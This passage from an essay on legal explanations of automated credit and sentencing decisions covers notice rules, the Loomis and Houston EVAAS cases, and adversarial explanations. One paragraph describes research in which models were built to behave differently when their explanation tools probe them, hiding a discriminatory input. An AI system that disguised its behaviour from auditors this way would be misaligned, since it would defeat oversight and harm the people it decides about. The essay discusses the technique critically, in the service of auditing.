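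| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally applies, but probably has little effect until December 2027 | The model scored you 2 out of a required 4, mainly because of your income and a missed payment, and our officer followed it. | An AI system helped us to decide. |
| US Regulation B | In force | Income; missed payment | You did not reach the required score. |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies from January 2027 | We refused your loan because of a score from an automated system. You can ask which data it used, correct errors and request a review by a person. | We refused your loan. |

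The European letter is the most useful to someone who wants to apply again, because it gives them a target. An applicant who has never missed a payment could notice the mistake from the American letter alone. In Colorado, a lender would normally have to send the federal notice as well, but state law lets it send a single notice if that notice also contains what the state requires.

The formula is so short that the lender could probably satisfy the Court of Justice by sending it with a sentence about how to use it. The Court objected that algorithms are hard to understand, but anyone can work through this one.

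The small neural network from earlier needs more care, because the weighted sum that imitates it leads to wrong advice about the missed payment. A letter based on that sum would be short and specific but false. Under any rule that requires factors or what-ifs, the lender should run the real model on each change before describing its effect.

Even if a letter explains a decision accurately, the applicant may learn very little from it about how the model treats anyone else, as Günther and colleagues proved for several kinds of local explanation. The letter can still be legally adequate, since its purpose is to let one person understand and challenge one decision. But a regulator can't judge a model by collecting such letters.

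### Two cases about secret scores

In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because he could not find out how COMPAS had rated him. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said the car had been used in a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The company that owned COMPAS would not reveal how the software weighted its inputs.

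The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It noted that the scores came from public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check that information for errors. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that men and women reoffend at different rates and that including sex made the scores more accurate, an argument close to the one European insurers can no longer use. It added that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

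The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence on their own. Reports that contain scores must also carry written warnings, including one that the company keeps its weights secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Under this ruling, Loomis was entitled to know the judge's reasons for his sentence, but not all of its causes. The trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but the shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right were equally sure that position had not affected their choice. If a high score added a year to a sentence, the judge's other reasons would not reveal it. Checking the inputs would not reveal a mistake in the weights or a fault in the program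 that calculates the score either.

Teachers in Houston, Texas, did better. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The district could dismiss teachers with low ratings. EVAAS's developer, SAS, treated the program as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores itself, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them with the limited access SAS allowed. The district also said it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores.

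In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' union could take its main claim to trial. Under the US Constitution, public employees with a right to their jobs cannot lose them without a fair procedure, and the judge found that these teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected the union's other main claims, including that the system was too irrational to be lawful. He did not think SAS had to disclose its secrets, because the district could instead stop using secret scores to dismiss people. The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

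The cases differ partly because Loomis could check his answers and the judge gave other grounds for the sentence, while a Houston teacher could lose a job over a score that even the employer could not check. In both cases the obstacle was a company's refusal to let people inspect its system, so neither was necessarily about opacity in the sense used here. Under the procedure in C-203/22, a court could have examined the secret material before deciding how much to disclose.

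### Explanations from someone who wants to win

A company that has to explain its decisions will prefer explanations that are hard to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this situation with cooperative ones, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, where the person producing the explanation wants it to be right. When a lender refuses an applicant, the two have opposing interests, and the lender chooses the explanation.

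Bordt and colleagues start from the fact that a complex model's decision has no single correct post hoc explanation. A lender has to choose a method, its settings and a group to compare the applicant with, and each choice can change the explanation. The lender can therefore pick the one that suits it best, and the applicant can't tell because they see only that one. An official with full access to the model could check, but Bordt and colleagues think the official would do better to examine the model directly, and would then no longer need the explanation.

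This is possible even with the one-line loan formula. The table compares one applicant, who has a score of 2, with four invented groups.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average missed payments | Average debt | Income | Missed payment | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 40,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Applicants at or just above the pass mark | 35,000 | 0.2 | 24,000 | −1 | −2.4 | +1.4 |
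| Applicants with the same income | 30,000 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Applicants who also missed one payment | 50,000 | 1 | 10,000 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are arithmetically correct. A lender that knew its payment records were unreliable and wanted to avoid questions about them could use the last row and blame the refusal entirely on income.

Regulators can reduce this freedom by prescribing the method. Regulation B names only the comparisons in the first two rows, and the one in the last row would probably fail its requirement that other methods give similar results. The two approved comparisons still rank the factors differently. This hardly matters with three inputs, because the lender would list both income and the missed payment. But when a model has 130 inputs and the lender can list only four reasons, the order could determine whether the applicant learns about the incorrect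 entry.

A lender could also build its model so that a prescribed method produces misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how. Both methods feed a model altered copies of a person's data, many of which look unlike any real person's. The researchers built models that used race or sex to decide about real people but switched to a harmless rule when the data looked artificial. The explanations often failed to reveal the forbidden input.

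One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that courts routinely deal with interested parties. An employer accused of discrimination has an incentive to say that it dismissed the worker for being late. The statement is still useful, because the worker's lawyer can ask for the records of other people who were late and kept their jobs. A lender's explanation could be tested in the same way. If the lender attributes its decision to a missed payment, a court can order it to rerun the model without that payment.

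This reply depends on someone having the power and money to test the explanation. Few people would hire a lawyer over a phone contract that costs €10 a month. The reply is also less effective against explanations that are true but selective, since rerunning the model would confirm every row of the table.

Independent auditors could do the testing for everyone at once. An auditor with access to the model can change the sex recorded in thousands of applications and count how many decisions change, without relying on the lender's stated reasons. To avoid the trick that Slack and colleagues used, the auditor should also compare the lender's decisions about real people and check that the model being tested made them. EU law provides some of the necessary access. Data protection authorities can see trade secrets under C-203/22, and the amended AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights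 obtain documents through the authorities that supervise AI systems.

Bordt and colleagues are right that such an auditor has little use for the lender's explanations, but they are still useful to the applicant. Even if an audit shows that a model does not discriminate, it may not reveal that one person's file contains someone else's missed payment. The auditor can also make the lender's letters more trustworthy by checking a sample of them to see whether the changes they describe would have led to approval.

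The other common reply is that lenders should use interpretable models for such decisions, as Rudin proposes. If the lender publishes its formula, applicants can calculate every row of the table, and the lender gains nothing by choosing one. None of the four rules requires this. Lenders would object that competitors could copy the formula and that applicants could manipulate it, for example by moving a debt into a relative's name for a month. The risk of manipulation is a good reason to avoid inputs that people can easily fake, but it matters little for income or missed payments, which the lender can verify.

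Publishing a lender's scoring formula would not show whether it is lawful. If the formula deducted 2 points for certain postcodes, everyone could see that, but someone would still have to find out who lives there and ask the lender to justify the deduction.
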